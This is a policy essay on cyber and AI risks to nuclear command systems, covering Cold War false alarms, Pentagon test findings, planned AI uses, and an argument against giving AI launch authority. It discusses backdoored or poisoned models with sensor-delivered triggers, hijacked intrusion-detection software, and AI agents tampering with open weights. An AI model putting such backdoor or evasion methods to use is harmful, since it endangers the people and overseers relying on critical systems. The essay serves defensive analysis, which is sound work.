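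By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm. The aircraft from which the President would command US forces in a nuclear war had also taken off, without the President, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation reached the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Many accounts say that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

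The second case began early on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Some minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles coming from submarines.

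All the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different posts.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own data were correct, but its staff had no way to see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

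Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false attack warning returned. NORAD had installed software to catch the error, but it didn't do so straight away, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers then changed the format of the test message and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

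The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was different because the bad data came from a sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe how the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov decided the alarm was false because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.

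Petrov also said that Soviet ground radars showed no attack, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only about 15. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes.

Forden and colleagues think that sunlight reflected off high clouds fooled the satellite. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out such light, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

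Petrov's decision probably mattered less than popular accounts suggest. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and a launch order, and Soviet plans at the time generally called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

### What a deliberate false signal could do

People drew different lessons from the American alarms. Brown told Carter that the 1979 incident was reassuring overall, because people had overridden a computer mistake. The next year, he warned that another malfunction might cause another false alert. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more worried. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

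These false attacks were accidental. The faulty chip sent different random numbers to different places, which helped to expose the error. An attacker who controlled the same message line could have sent every post the same believable number of missiles and increased it at a believable rate. The direct sensor data would still have contradicted the message. To get past that check, the attacker would also have had to deceive the sensors or break into whatever software the officers used to compare the two.

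The 1983 alarm is closer to an attack on a sensor, and Petrov had less to check it against. He relied mainly on an assumption about how a war would start. An attacker who knew this could have simulated hundreds of launches.

Time pressure would also help an attacker. NORAD operators have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack, according to Johnson and Krabill (2020) in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*. In 1979 the officers had doubts within one minute but needed nearly six to reach a formal judgement.

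Hart and Goldwater also considered the opposite danger, that someone could feed stray data into the system just before a real attack. They noticed that staff were confused in June 1980 even after everyone knew the data were wrong, and questioned whether the same people could have handled a real attack while looking for the source of an error. False warnings might therefore help an attacker even if nobody believes them.

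### What official testers have found

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is one of the most detailed public assessments of these risks. The board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study. The report ranks attackers by skill and money. The weakest use known flaws, stronger ones discover new flaws, and the strongest can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in well-protected systems, for example by tampering with parts before delivery. The board thought only a few countries could do this, including the United States, China and Russia.

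The task force found that the United States regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability but had not assessed most of them end to end against the strongest attackers, though an earlier Air Force study had examined part of the land-based missile force. This didn't prove that the nuclear systems were weak, but the results for other military systems were poor. Small teams of friendly hackers, using tools that anyone could download, disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to restart them without the cyber attack.

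The Defense Science Board concluded that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks. It still expected nuclear deterrence to hold, partly because the few states able to mount such attacks had a lot to lose and the United States could probably identify them. That argument applies to deliberate attacks by governments that expect retaliation. It is weaker for a state that thinks it can hide, or one that breaks in to spy and accidentally causes a malfunction.

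The board's finding is now 13 years old. In 2017 Congress ordered yearly assessments of how well the nuclear command system would withstand cyber attacks, but the results are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much has improved.

An incident in October 2010 shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a fault. Launch crews at a US Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly fitted circuit card and said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. When the failure first appeared on their screens, the crews couldn't have known that it wasn't an attack.

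*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) covers weapon systems more generally, reviewing tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development. Testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

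GAO didn't identify the weapons, so its findings don't show that any nuclear system had these flaws. The developers may also have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the Pentagon had not tested every programme, and its testers did not imitate the full range of attackers. GAO expected the known flaws to be only a fraction of the total. It also thought the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems designed without adequate attention to cyber security, as Axios reported in *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

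Also in 2018, researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. They pointed out that states developed many nuclear weapons systems when computing was young and few people thought about malicious attacks. They considered attempted cyber attacks on these systems relatively likely, and worried that leaders might launch weapons because they trusted false information. This was a policy study, not a test of real equipment, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed.

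A later GAO audit, described in Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*, found improvements in several areas but also contracts with unclear cyber security requirements or none at all. Similar gaps in a contract for an AI system could leave a defence ministry without the access it needs to look for backdoors.

The Pentagon also has fewer people overseeing its tests. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered cuts at the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's cyber assessment team fell from ten civilian posts to five, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The team for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 posts to three and recovered only to nine. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 but 173 in 2025, partly because of the staff cuts. Breaking Defense's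 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The cyber team has mostly recovered, so the larger concern is probably the systems the office no longer examines.

### Old equipment and its replacements

Much of the American nuclear command system is old, which gives it some protection. Until 2019, a network that helps coordinate US nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks and computers from the 1970s. An attacker can't use the internet to reach a machine that isn't connected to it, and few people know how to write malicious software for such unusual equipment. A rule-based program also has no training data to poison or weights to edit.

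Attackers can still get into isolated systems. In 2008, an infected flash drive compromised the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Defense Science Board. The board also describes a Soviet operation, beginning in the late 1970s, that rigged 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings to transmit every keystroke to Soviet intelligence. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it. Johnson and Krabill write that a nuclear-powered submarine is hard to reach at sea but more exposed when it docks for maintenance.

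Old equipment can also have weaknesses that newer designs avoid. Engineers can build a new system with encrypted links, signed software and records of every change, which are harder to add to a machine from the 1970s. Modernisation could therefore make nuclear command safer in some ways while giving attackers more software and more connections to attack.

The United States is replacing a large part of its nuclear forces. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers programmes for a new land-based missile, a new class of missile submarine, missile-warning satellites, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. GAO found that major weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. At that pace, a programme that began in 2026 would deliver in 2038, long after any AI model chosen at the start had become obsolete. Developers would have to either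 keep the old model or replace it repeatedly, checking each replacement for tampering.

Connections to other military networks may matter more to the security of nuclear command systems than the age of their equipment. The Pentagon is developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a system meant to link the armed services and speed up commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the plan includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and using AI to organise and analyse incoming information. If the Pentagon carries this out, tampered data or a hijacked model in a conventional system could affect what nuclear commanders see.

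A later Defense Science Board task force recommended more separation, advising that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. The two plans may be compatible, since engineers can build links that carry data in only one direction. A one-way link would stop an intruder at the receiving end from controlling the sending system, but it would still deliver any false data sent through it.

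### Where AI stands in 2026

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports a panel discussion in which US Air Force and Space Force officers described uses for AI in nuclear command. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to process large amounts of data quickly and to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in cyber security.

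An error in choosing the route could be serious. Launch orders are coded, so software that only chose the route shouldn't be able to forge one. But attackers who hijacked it could send a genuine order down a link they had blocked, and the forces might receive it too late or not at all, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

Neuman acknowledged that AI is only as good as its data, and said a person must therefore check that the data are right. This check would work only if the person had another source to compare the data with, as the officers at SAC and the Pentagon did in 1979.

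Other plans would bring AI closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would like to give a President options within minutes instead of hours. He has ruled out letting AI make the decision. He also called for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another and how AI might influence nuclear decisions indirectly, according to TechSpot (2024).

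*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, November 2026) describes existing American missile-warning systems as semi-automated, in which machines detect and track possible launches and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

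Software like this could help with accidents like the one in 1983. Agahi notes that AI could also recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, which might have shortened some of the Cold War alarms. But a model that combined the sensors' data could hide the kind of separate readings that showed the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 to be false, unless officers could still see those readings and had time to check them.

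*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives the best recent public summary of how much priority the Pentagon places on nuclear uses of AI. The two defence analysts wrote in June that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. They said work on nuclear uses was continuing, for example on AI for the cyber security of NC3.

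| Use | Public status | Level of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Suggested in 2025 | 1 |
| Defending NC3 networks | Work under way in 2026 | Doesn't fit one level, since it may have access to many systems |
| Conventional planning and intelligence | In use in 2026 | 2, if the results reach nuclear staffs |
| Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | 3 |
| Combining warning data | Planned in September 2026 | 3 |
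| Preparing options for the President | Wanted in 2024 | 4 |
| Choosing routes for orders | Suggested in 2025 | Doesn't fit the levels, but close to launch |

None of these uses gives AI launch authority. The slow progress in NC3 itself is only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon's main effort is at level 2, the level that worries Shanahan. An intelligence summary about an enemy's missile movements, for example, might start as conventional work but reach the officers who advise the President.

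### Russia, China, Britain and France

Much less is known about the other nuclear powers' command systems. These countries have published few details, and their promises to keep humans in control don't specify which software supports those humans.

Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that could partly automate retaliation. The National Security Archive noted in 2012 that only declassification by Russia could clarify how Perimeter had developed, and outsiders still don't know whether it uses modern machine learning. Johnson and Krabill's impression, from public writing in 2020 or earlier, was that Russian analysts tended to regard Russia's nuclear network as fairly isolated and therefore relatively safe from cyber attack. Those analysts might have reasons to sound more confident than they are.

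Chinese analysts were more worried and, according to Johnson and Krabill, regarded any intrusion into China's nuclear command system as highly escalatory, even if it was only for spying. The victim of an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack. This gives China a reason to protect its systems carefully, but a rival could also provoke a crisis just by spying on them. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces, China is building up its early warning systems and moving towards being able to launch before incoming missiles land. That would leave less time to question a false alarm and might make automated analysis more attractive.

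Britain and France have a weaker reason to automate. They rely mainly on submarines that can hide at sea and retaliate after an attack, so neither needs to decide within minutes of a warning. They may still use AI in planning, intelligence or communications, but neither has published enough for outsiders to judge.

### AI tools for attackers and defenders

AI also affects the security of systems that contain no AI, because it can help people find flaws in ordinary software. Johnson and Krabill predicted in 2020 that it would greatly reduce the skill and labour needed to search for weaknesses, even in well-protected nuclear systems. They also expected it to help defenders find flaws in their own code and notice unusual activity on their networks.

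The Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing experiments showed that, by 2026, part of the prediction about attackers had come true for attacks on AI models. But the AI agents in those experiments worked on openly available weights, and an attacker would still need access to a closed military system to tamper with it. The results therefore suggest that expertise is becoming less of an obstacle than access.

Flaws in ordinary software could help attackers gain access. GAO noted that many weapon systems contain commercial and open-source software, along with any flaws in it. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search open-source code for flaws. Defenders have an advantage with secret military code because they can search it directly, while an attacker must first steal a copy or probe the system from outside.

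After defenders find a flaw, they have to fix it without breaking anything else, and staff who run a nuclear command system can't install a repair before testing it carefully. An attacker can exploit a newly discovered flaw as soon as they can reach it. If a system has 200 serious flaws and the defenders' AI tool finds 95% of them, ten remain, and an attacker might need only one.

Johnson and Krabill warn that adding machine learning to a network's defences may give attackers more places to interfere. Programs that detect intruders usually need to monitor much of the network, and some can also block traffic or disconnect machines. If attackers hijacked such a program in NC3, they might get it to ignore them, or to cut off a working link during a crisis.

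## Why does the risk of hijacking count against AI control of launch?

The security argument against giving AI launch authority has five premises, which combine what researchers know about models with a few facts about nuclear weapons.

1. Attackers can alter or mislead a system that learned its behaviour from data.
2. Nobody can certify that a particular large model is free of tampering.
3. States have the strongest reasons and the best means to attack a rival's launch system.
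4. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.
5. Giving an AI system launch authority removes the last independent check on its output.

If all five are true, a state that gave an AI system launch authority would accept a risk of catastrophe that it could neither measure nor reverse. Supporters of automation can't show that the system is secure, and opponents can't show that a successful attack is likely, so whether this risk settles the matter depends on which side has the burden of proof. The United States already puts that burden on the designers of its nuclear weapons, who have to meet the limit of one in a billion on premature detonation. It would be strange to ask less of a system that decides whether to fire those weapons.

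Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that machine-learning tools were too immature to carry out high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, partly because attackers could fool them with false inputs or poison their training data. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general, and adds that a compromised system isn't really autonomous, because an outsider is influencing it. A state that automated launch because people are fallible might therefore end up giving attackers control of the decision.

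### How well the premises hold up

There is strong evidence that attackers with the right access could alter or mislead AI models. Nobody has publicly done this to a working military system, and most of the behaviours researchers have planted were simple, but one simple wrong output from a launch system would be enough to cause a disaster.

It is also well established that there is no way to certify a large model as clean, though better detection methods could change this. The problem affects official safety reviews as well as research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) points out that earlier reviews of nuclear systems could assume that engineers could test the technology adequately, and that this may no longer be true.

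States clearly have the means to attempt such an attack, but their motive depends on what the attack would do. Most states would like to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, while very few would want to set them off, since they would probably be the target. There is therefore much stronger reason to expect states to attempt attacks that prevent a launch than attacks that cause one.

Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch, though bombers can turn back until they release their weapons. Engineers could build missiles that destroy themselves in flight on command, but an enemy who learned to send that command could disarm the whole force.

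Giving an AI system launch authority removes more independent checks in some designs than in others. A system that could launch without human officers would lose the kind of check that exposed the false American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The launch crews would be a poor substitute, because their job is to confirm that an order is genuine, and an AI system with launch authority would send genuine orders. A state could keep some protection by adding a simple device that blocked any launch unless separate sensors had detected nuclear explosions. An attacker would then have to defeat the device as well as the model. But each added check of this kind would also reduce the AI system's actual authority to launch.

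### People can be compromised too

Attackers can bribe, deceive or coerce people, and no background check can prove that an officer is loyal. The fair comparison is between a hijacked model and a corrupted human, and at first glance the human might do no better.

The main advantage of people is that an attacker usually has to corrupt them one at a time. Suppose a launch needs two officers, and an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each of them, independently of the other. The chance of corrupting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If two copies of one model replace the officers, and there is a 1% chance that the attacker has planted a backdoor in the model, the chance that both copies are compromised is 1 in 100. The copies have the same weights, so a backdoor in one is also in the other, and the second copy adds no protection.

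Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, use the two-person rule to illustrate a general principle of security. No computer system is perfectly secure, so defenders try to make attacks too costly or risky to be practical. If arming a weapon requires two people, an attacker needs two insiders instead of one.

Using two different models would recover some of this protection, but attacks that beat one model often work on others, as the Gray Swan competitions showed. If an attack has a 1% chance of beating the first model, and a 50% chance of beating the second when it does, the chance of beating both is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. That only halves the risk compared with using two copies of the same model. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends mixing different kinds of technology in nuclear command systems for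 much the same reason, but warns that different technologies are harder to make work together.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is too low, though, because the officers have had the same training and may be looking at the same screen. If there is also a 0.5% chance that both receive the same false warning and believe it, their combined risk of failure rises to about 0.51%, or roughly 1 in 200. If the false warning would also fool the models, the risk for two copies rises to about 1.5%, or 1 in 67. The officers would then be about three times as safe as the models, rather than a hundred times.

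| Who must agree to a launch | Risk from subversion or tampering alone | Risk with a shared false warning added |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Two copies of one model | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 67 |

These numbers are invented, and real ones don't exist, but they show that a second person adds much less if both people depend on the same information.

A recent incident shows how people can all come to believe the same false thing without an attacker. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Adding more officers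 to the chain of command would not have helped if they had all relied on that intelligence report.

Trying to bribe an officer also risks exposing the attacker, because the officer may report the offer. A model doesn't report attempts to tamper with it, and an attacker who has a copy can practise on it in private.

If a model replaced launch officers, engineers would still have to train, install and update it. An attacker who recruited or coerced one of them might be able to corrupt every copy at once. Dividing the engineers' work between several people, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, would give AI developers something like a two-person rule. Without such a rule, automation could reduce the number of corrupt insiders an attacker needs from two to one.

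### Would a closed network and a purpose-built model be safe?

A sensible state would not connect a launch system to the internet or run it on a public chatbot. It could train a small model on its own data, install it on an isolated network and give only vetted staff access. This would stop most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, including poisoned web pages and almost all casual attempts at prompt injection.

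Stuxnet is the best-known public example of an attack on an isolated system. The malicious software damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems were not connected to the internet. Lindsay attributes it to the United States and Israel, and says the attackers began with reconnaissance on the plant's network to learn how the plant worked, and only later interfered with valves and rotors.

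Stuxnet also supports the other side of the argument, because it was so hard to carry out. Lindsay writes that it took many years of preparation and a lot of intelligence work, and that a working nuclear command system should be an even harder target. The attackers would need detailed knowledge of the equipment and the staff's routines. They would have to rehearse the operation to convince their own commanders that it would work, and they would want a connection back to the target to follow progress and send new instructions. Lindsay thinks that even mature agencies such as the US National Security Agency would find this difficult, and that non-state groups are unlikely to have much ability to do it.

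A closed network keeps out most attackers, but the few that remain are powerful states, which have the strongest interest in a rival's nuclear weapons. Lindsay adds that any state attacking a nuclear command system would want some protection in case the operation failed or the victim discovered it. The most likely attackers are therefore other nuclear powers.

A backdoor would spare attackers some of the difficulties that the makers of Stuxnet faced. If a corrupt supplier or engineer planted it during training, the state's own staff would bring it into the closed network as part of the approved model. The attacker wouldn't need a connection afterwards, since the trigger could arrive through a sensor.

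But without a connection, the attacker couldn't check that the backdoor had survived later training and updates, or that the state had put that version of the model into service. A government planning a war would be rash to rely on a weapon it couldn't test. This is a serious practical obstacle, and laboratory experiments on backdoors provide little evidence about it, because the researchers could always test their own models.

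A model built for this single purpose would be easier to protect than a general one, but its developers would have to rely heavily on simulated attacks to train it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no real data on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, because nobody has ever launched one against a nuclear-armed state. Anyone who could tamper with the simulator could influence what the model learned to treat as an attack, and developers would have few real examples to expose the error.

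### Ordinary software can be hacked as well

Much of the argument applies to any automated launch system, whether or not it uses machine learning. A missile launched by a program of hand-written rules cannot be recalled either. A hostile state would have the same reasons to attack the program, and letting the program decide whether to launch would remove the same human check.

Ordinary software also fails without any attacker. Horowitz and colleagues mention eight American F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications in 2007 when a software fault appeared as they crossed the International Date Line. Testers had presumably not thought to check how the software would handle the crossing.

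Hand-written programs are different because careful engineers can make a small one very reliable. NASA virtually eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, which had about 500,000 lines of code, by having teams of engineers check it exhaustively. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, and Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow uses. A simple launch program might be one of those uses. Avin and Amadae note that engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that code doesn't contain certain kinds of flaw.

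Engineers can't check what a model has learned as thoroughly as this, and attackers can mislead it even when its code contains no errors.

| | Hand-written program | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to alter it | Changing the code or the machine it runs on | The same, plus changing the training data or weights |
| Ways to mislead it | False data, or inputs that exploit a flaw in the code or rules | The same, plus inputs crafted to exploit what it learned |
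| Ways to check it | Reading the code, testing and sometimes proof | Testing and partial analysis of the weights |
| Can anyone recall the missile? | No | No |

So a state that rejected AI for launch decisions but accepted a simpler automatic system would avoid only part of the danger. Engineers could check the simpler system more thoroughly, but it would be worse at handling situations its designers had not foreseen. The risk of hijacking is an extra reason not to use learned models in a role where any automation would already be dangerous.

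### Weapons that don't fire, and suspicions that they won't

A hijacked launch system might also fail to fire when it should. Lindsay describes how attackers could disable an automated deterrent by cutting off the sensors that detect an attack or blocking the commands that trigger retaliation. If the system used a learned model, they could instead plant a backdoor that made the model classify a real attack as a false alarm, and the owner might not find out until the missiles had landed.

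The motive for this kind of attack is clear, and there are precedents. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control over nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned about it through spies, and it frightened them badly. Lindsay also cites a report that the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems.

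Disabling a rival's weapons can make nuclear war more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, examine a crisis in which one nuclear state has secretly gained the ability to disrupt another's command system. States can usually show off their nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but they have to hide their access to an enemy's computers, because the enemy would fix the weakness if it knew.

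Suppose two states are arguing over a disputed province. State A has secretly disabled State B's launch system and thinks there is only a 10% chance that B could retaliate against a nuclear attack. B knows nothing about this and puts the chance at 90%. A now expects to do well in a war and demands the whole province. B thinks A must be bluffing and refuses. A can't prove its advantage without losing it, so the two governments may never agree on terms that both prefer to fighting. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem and considers it the most dangerous of 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, because it could happen even when leaders are thinking clearly.

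A might also be wrong that its backdoor still works. If an update had disabled it, A could start a war believing B was defenceless and then face full retaliation.

One fear is that if B suspected its system was compromised, it would rush to use its weapons before it lost them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized part of its territory. Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons through a cyber attack. Others learned that they could do this to the neighbour. In a third group both sides had this ability, and in a fourth neither did.

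In the first scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Nuclear weapons were used by 21% of the teams that could only attack and 11% of those that could both attack and be attacked. None of the other teams used them, including those that knew only that their own command system was vulnerable. Many players on those teams said the weakness had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work.

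The researchers concluded that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Even some teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans. However, the nuclear-use percentages come from only a handful of teams, and the players were a mix of officials, academics, students and others who knew they were in a game. Real leaders might be more or less cautious.

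Some vulnerable teams planned to let junior commanders launch on their own authority, or to automate retaliation so that a cyber attack on their command system couldn't stop it. One team wanted to tell its opponent about the arrangement as a deterrent. If a real state automated retaliation with a learned model, it would be putting a hackable system in charge of its weapons because it feared hacking.

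Suspicions about a model could be harder to settle because there is no reliable way to certify it. A rival could falsely claim to have planted a backdoor in a state's launch model, and even a clean scan couldn't fully disprove the claim. The state might then have to replace the model during a crisis or carry on without knowing whether its deterrent worked. Nobody appears to have tested how leaders would respond to such a bluff. But Shanahan warns that other governments' belief that a state was bringing AI into its nuclear command system could be destabilising, whether or not it was true.

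### A war provoked by somebody else

The claim that somebody would want to cause a launch is the hardest part of the argument to support. One possible attacker is a third party that hopes two other countries will destroy each other. Cold War strategists called a war started this way a catalytic war, after the chemical catalysts that start a reaction and come out of it unchanged. They worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

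Johnson's 2021 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible that a third party could set off a nuclear war between two other states. The third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon if it can manipulate the information those states rely on. In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, it deceives two rivals into blaming each other for a cyber attack. One expects a nuclear strike and attacks first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression. In another, false reports that a country is moving its mobile missiles lead its rival to strike pre-emptively. Cyber attacks are difficult to trace, and governments in a crisis tend to blame an existing enemy.

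Johnson's real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. The minister had believed a fabricated threat, but he responded with an angry message, and there was time to correct the mistake.

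Automated launch would make this sort of provocation more dangerous. Johnson's third party has to deceive leaders who can telephone each other, ask for more evidence or wait. If one side had given an AI system launch authority, the third party would need to deceive only that system. If both sides had, a false warning could trigger a launch by one and an automatic response by the other before anyone worked out who was responsible.

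Lindsay is sceptical of plots like this, because it is hard to explain why anyone would expect to gain from a nuclear war. Most governments would fear fallout, economic collapse or discovery. A group that wants mass destruction for its own sake wouldn't be deterred by these, but it would probably lack the skill. Johnson agrees that a direct attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, although AI may make such an attack easier for them.

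However, a hijacking could cause a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Lindsay notes that even the best hackers make mistakes. A state that tampered with a rival's model to stop it from firing might accidentally make it fire. Experiments on emergent misalignment have shown that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in ways the trainers didn't intend, and an attacker working in secret on a system it couldn't test would have even less control over the result. Such an accident seems a more credible route to a launch than a deliberate plot by a third party.

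### What the argument leaves open

None of this shows how likely an attack is. No cases of a hijacked launch system are public, and governments keep most of the relevant information secret. Lindsay considers all 21 escalation scenarios very unlikely, but argues that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war matters. Avin and Amadae acknowledge that it is often hard to trace a plausible path from a compromised system on the edge of nuclear command to an unauthorised launch. Giving an AI system launch authority would make that path much shorter, because the compromised system could send the order itself.

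The risk of hijacking also isn't a reason to reject every use of AI in the nuclear enterprise. Background work such as maintenance carries little risk because its mistakes, unlike a launch, can usually be corrected. If a model wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, a technician can inspect the pump and will lose only a few hours.

Warning software and systems that recommend options to a leader are harder cases. A person still makes the decision, but Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports concerns that an adversary could feed such systems malicious data and make them give disastrous advice.

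Even perfect security would not make AI fit to control a launch, because a model that nobody had tampered with could still mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, lists four technical problems besides attacks by adversaries: how well individual systems perform, how they interact, gaps in their training data, and tools that don't suit the task.

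Finally, the argument covers only one drawback of AI launch control, the risk of hijacking, and none of the possible benefits. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a threat to launch automatically may be more credible than one that a leader could back out of. A government that expected to lose its leaders and command posts in a surprise attack might consider that added credibility worth the risk of hijacking.

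## Is there a case for automating launch all the same?

There is a serious case for automating nuclear retaliation, though few specialists accept it. Supporters hope automation would make threats more credible and remove an enemy's temptation to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they ordered a response. The closest known precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Russia inherited.

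### What Perimeter did

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a more modest Perimeter system than popular accounts do, which often call it "Dead Hand" and say it would have launched the Soviet arsenal by itself. The paper cautions that the evidence is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Soviet planners mainly expected to retaliate after an attack had landed, so they needed a way to get a launch order to their forces despite the damage. In peacetime, those forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command. This command opened the channels that would carry a launch order and gave at least one reserve command post conditional authority to issue one, but it did not itself order a launch.

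The reserve post could use that authority only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for explosions, then checked whether it still had a communications link to the leaders. If it didn't, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter's special missiles could then transmit the order from the air directly to the silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command.

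*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of the system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these communications missiles relayed a launch order to a ballistic missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range on the Pacific coast. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic.

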